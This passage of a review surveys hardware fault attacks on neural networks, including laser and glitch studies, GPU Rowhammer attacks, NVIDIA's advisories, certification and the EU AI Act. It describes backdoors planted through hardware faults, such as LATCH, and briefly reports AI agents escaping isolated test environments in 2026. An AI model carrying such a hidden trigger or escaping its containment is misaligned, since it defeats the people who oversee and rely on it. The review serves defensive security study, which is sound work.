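| 2020 | 2 | laser; clock glitch | microcontroller; FPGA |
| 2021 | 2 | laser (both) | microcontrollers |
| 2022 | 1 | clock glitch | microcontroller |
| 2023 | 2 | laser; laser and electromagnetic pulse | microcontrollers |
| 2024 | 2 | laser; clock glitch | microcontroller; FPGA |
| 2025 | 5 | electromagnetic pulse (2); clock glitch (2); voltage glitch | microcontrollers (2); FPGAs (2); Intel stick |
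| 2026 | 3 | electromagnetic pulse (2); electromagnetic pulse and voltage glitch | microcontrollers (2); memory chip |

Eight of the 18 studies date from 2025 or 2026, and 2026 is not over. Some dates are debatable. For example, the table lists the safe-error attack by Hector and colleagues under 2024, but the reference list in the same paper gives 2023.

Four of the five studies up to 2021 used a laser, but none since 2025 did. Of the latest eight, five used electromagnetic pulses and three used clock or voltage glitches. These methods usually don't require opening the chip's package and need cheaper equipment, which probably helped more groups take part.

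Researchers have also attacked a wider range of applications. In one of the 2025 studies, Etim and Szefer used voltage glitches against a machine-learning program that corrects errors in reading a quantum computer's results. According to Hommes and colleagues, faults in the early layers caused more wrong answers than faults in the later ones.

The table is a selection, so it gives only a rough idea of the growth. It leaves out Rowhammer, the two attacks on shared FPGAs from 2020 and 2021, the 2021 attack that lowered the voltage of graphics processors through their drivers, and the 2026 study of the Intel stick by Kučerák and colleagues. Adding the FPGA and graphics processor attacks would raise the count to three for 2020 and four for 2021. The year 2025 would still have the most studies, but the increase would look less steep.

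### Who does the research and where they publish

Two groups of researchers co-wrote seven of the ten studies that reported physical experiments before 2025, but only two of the eight since then. Members of the *DeepLaser* team in Singapore co-wrote five of these nine. Pierre-Alain Moëllic of CEA, a French public research organisation, and Jean-Max Dutertre of Mines Saint-Étienne, an engineering school, co-wrote the other four. Most of the recent studies come from newcomers, such as the team at Radboud University in the Netherlands that led the work on LATCH.

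None of the 17 earlier studies appeared at a machine-learning or computer-vision conference. Most appeared in electronics journals or at conferences on chip design, failure analysis, computer safety or security. The researchers who use gradients to search for damaging bits presented their work at two leading computer-vision conferences, the Bit-Flip Attack at ICCV and TBT, the backdoor attack that followed it, at CVPR. *DeepHammer* and *GPUHammer* appeared at USENIX Security, one of the main computer-security conferences. Rakin and Fan worked on both the Bit-Flip Attack and *DeepHammer*, so the last two research communities overlap.

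The physical-attack researchers follow this other work closely, as their citations show. In 2023, Dumont and colleagues cited the Bit-Flip Attack, DeepHammer and DeepSteal, and adapted the Bit-Flip Attack to their laser. They also tried DeepSteal's approach to model theft in a simulation, using bit-sets instead of Rowhammer flips. With 500 random images, they recovered 91.9% of the top bits of an MNIST network with about 109,000 parameters.

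The evidence that machine-learning researchers read the laser work is weaker. Rakin and colleagues discussed *DeepLaser* in 2019, but in one passage they mistook its laser attack for Rowhammer. One reason for the imbalance may be that anyone with a laser can use a published search method, but a machine-learning group without one can do little with a map of a chip's flash memory.

In 2021, Dumont and colleagues described an urgent need for AI theorists and physical-security researchers to work together. They argued that experimenters can use theory to decide where to aim. For example, some methods for making adversarial examples change very few pixels, which suits a laser that can alter only a few values at a time. One method changes a single pixel and succeeds about 30% of the time on standard image datasets. Another changes up to ten pixels and succeeds more than 95% of the time on CIFAR10.

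LATCH is the kind of combination Dumont and colleagues had in mind, because it joins a measured hardware fault to a backdoor and then tests the result against detectors from machine-learning research. They also wanted to apply a lesson from work on adversarial examples, where researchers had broken many published defences because the original tests were too weak. The same could happen with defences against changed weights.

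### NVIDIA's advice on Rowhammer

The best-documented manufacturer response concerns graphics cards. Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about *GPUHammer* on 15 January 2025 and also informed large cloud providers, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. NVIDIA issued an advisory on 9 July, according to The Register's *Nvidia warns its GPUs* (2025). The company confirmed the finding, recommended system-level error correction (ECC) and gave instructions for different products, according to SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against Nvidia GPU*. NVIDIA added that the risk varies with the memory chip, platform, design and settings (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

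That last statement was reasonable but hard for outsiders to check. In an ordinary computer, researchers can test dozens of memory modules by swapping them. On a graphics card the memory is soldered to the board, so testing a new chip means buying or renting another card, which can cost thousands of dollars. The soldering also prevents researchers from watching the signals between processor and memory. Gururaj Saileshwar, who led the University of Toronto team, compares the work to "hammering blind" in the university's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* and recalls that the team nearly gave up. NVIDIA is much better placed to find out which cards are vulnerable.

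Lin and colleagues agreed that ECC corrected the single-bit flips they had seen, but warned that it did not fix the underlying flaw. Newer cards such as the H100 and RTX 5090 have error correction inside the memory chips. The researchers thought this probably hid single-bit flips on those cards, and that a future attack might defeat it by flipping several bits at once.

ECC, which NVIDIA had recommended, would also have stopped *GPUBreach* in April 2026, according to a security notice from OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing capacity among research institutions. *GPUThor* then overcame ECC on an RTX A6000. NVIDIA published a new notice on 21 August 2026, four days before the researchers made the attack public, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

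The new notice, as OSG summarises it, recommends several measures together:

- switch on ECC and the IOMMU, the unit that limits which parts of the host computer's memory a card can reach
- use data-centre products where security matters most
- watch for memory errors and unexpected resets
- review which users share a card

OSG warns administrators not to treat ECC as a complete defence, and adds that a driver update alone will not solve the problem.

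These measures protect the host computer better than they protect a neural network. The IOMMU can't stop an attacker who controls the card's memory from changing weights or code stored there. Even the host is only partly protected, since *GPUThor* got past both ECC and the IOMMU.

The researchers advise against letting customers who do not trust one another share a graphics card. They also suggest treating a sudden rise in corrected errors as a possible attack, but the restriction on sharing is more useful for protecting a model. The Next Web points out that this restriction conflicts with the business of companies that rent out shared cards by the hour. It also argues that a card with a single user is at risk if it runs untrusted code, such as a package that a training script has downloaded.

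Moving to data-centre cards is sensible on present evidence, since the published tests produced no bit flips on cards with HBM memory, but it does not guarantee protection. The Next Web, citing BleepingComputer, writes that the takeover method might still work on A100 server cards. An attacker would first have to flip suitable bits there, which nobody has yet reported doing on a working card. The researchers say a full solution requires new memory hardware that can correct several wrong bits or limit how often a program activates a row.

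### From smartcards to neural networks

Smartcard manufacturers have dealt with physical attacks for much longer. Smartcard certification schemes cover such attacks, as Dumont and colleagues noted in 2021. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation, the laboratory rates an attack by the time, skill, equipment, access and inside knowledge it requires. A card can therefore earn a certificate even if an attack is possible, as long as it is difficult enough.

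Dumont and colleagues designed their 2023 experiment as a model for such an evaluation. After the team submitted the paper, Mathieu Dumont joined SGS Brightsight, a company that tests products for security certification.

Failure is harder to define for a neural network than for a smartcard. If a fault reveals a card's secret key or bypasses its PIN check, the attack has clearly succeeded. A network usually gets worse gradually. In the 2023 experiment, accuracy kept falling until the laser had set ten bits. An evaluator can report the loss of accuracy after each fault, but someone still has to decide how large a loss counts as failure, based on what the network is used for. An error rate that is a nuisance in a program that sorts pictures of clothes could be dangerous in a medical device.

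The comparison also leaves out rare but important errors. A backdoor such as LATCH barely affects average accuracy until the attacker triggers it, so a laboratory that measured only average accuracy under random faults would pass a network that contains one.

In 2023, Dumont and colleagues described certification for machine-learning systems as still to come. An April 2026 talk at ICMC, a conference on certified cryptographic products, suggests that a gap remained in how these systems are evaluated. The talk's abstract, *From Glitches to Leaks* (ICMC, 2026), describes attacks on AI hardware as "a blind spot in current evaluation frameworks".

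The speakers had tested a commercial neural-network accelerator in an object-detection system. Their faults made it report objects that were not there and miss real ones, both with high confidence, while the device continued to run normally. Over thousands of trials, they timed the faults by using the device's electromagnetic emissions to tell which stage of the calculation was under way. Many earlier experiments had relied on a timing signal from the target program. The abstract does not identify the chip or give a success rate, so it is better evidence that existing tools can test such hardware than of how vulnerable the hardware is. The speakers called for a structured framework for these tests.

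### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Dumont and colleagues cited the EU AI Act, then still a draft, in arguing that critical AI systems urgently needed certification. Article 15 of the final Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle.

The robustness duty covers errors and faults inside a system or in its surroundings, and the Article mentions redundancy and backup plans as possible solutions. The cybersecurity duty covers attempts by outsiders to change how a system behaves by exploiting its weaknesses. Its examples include manipulated training data, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

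Article 15's general wording plausibly covers lasers, electromagnetic pulses and Rowhammer, though it names none of them, because an attacker who changes a weight alters the system's outputs by exploiting a weakness. But the Article only requires cybersecurity measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. The maker of a device that anyone can pick up and open would find it harder to justify ignoring fault attacks than a company whose server runs only its own programs in a locked room.

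These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, for example in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

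### Reports of attacks outside the laboratory

All 18 studies in the table by Hommes and colleagues are laboratory experiments. In *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, which covers the attacks disclosed in April 2026, Sims states that nobody has reported a Rowhammer attack against real victims.

The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no such attacks have happened, because fault attacks leave few traces. Many of the errors disappear at the next read or restart. An owner who notices a few wrong answers may well blame the model. If ECC is off, the card may not record the error.

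Still, attacks of this kind will probably be rare, because attackers usually have easier options. The Next Web mentions two cases from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents escaped from isolated test environments, and neither involved a hardware flaw. Rowhammer on graphics cards may soon take less effort, since Lin and colleagues plan to publish the *GPUThor* code on 15 November 2026, but an attacker would still have to adapt the code to cause wrong predictions.
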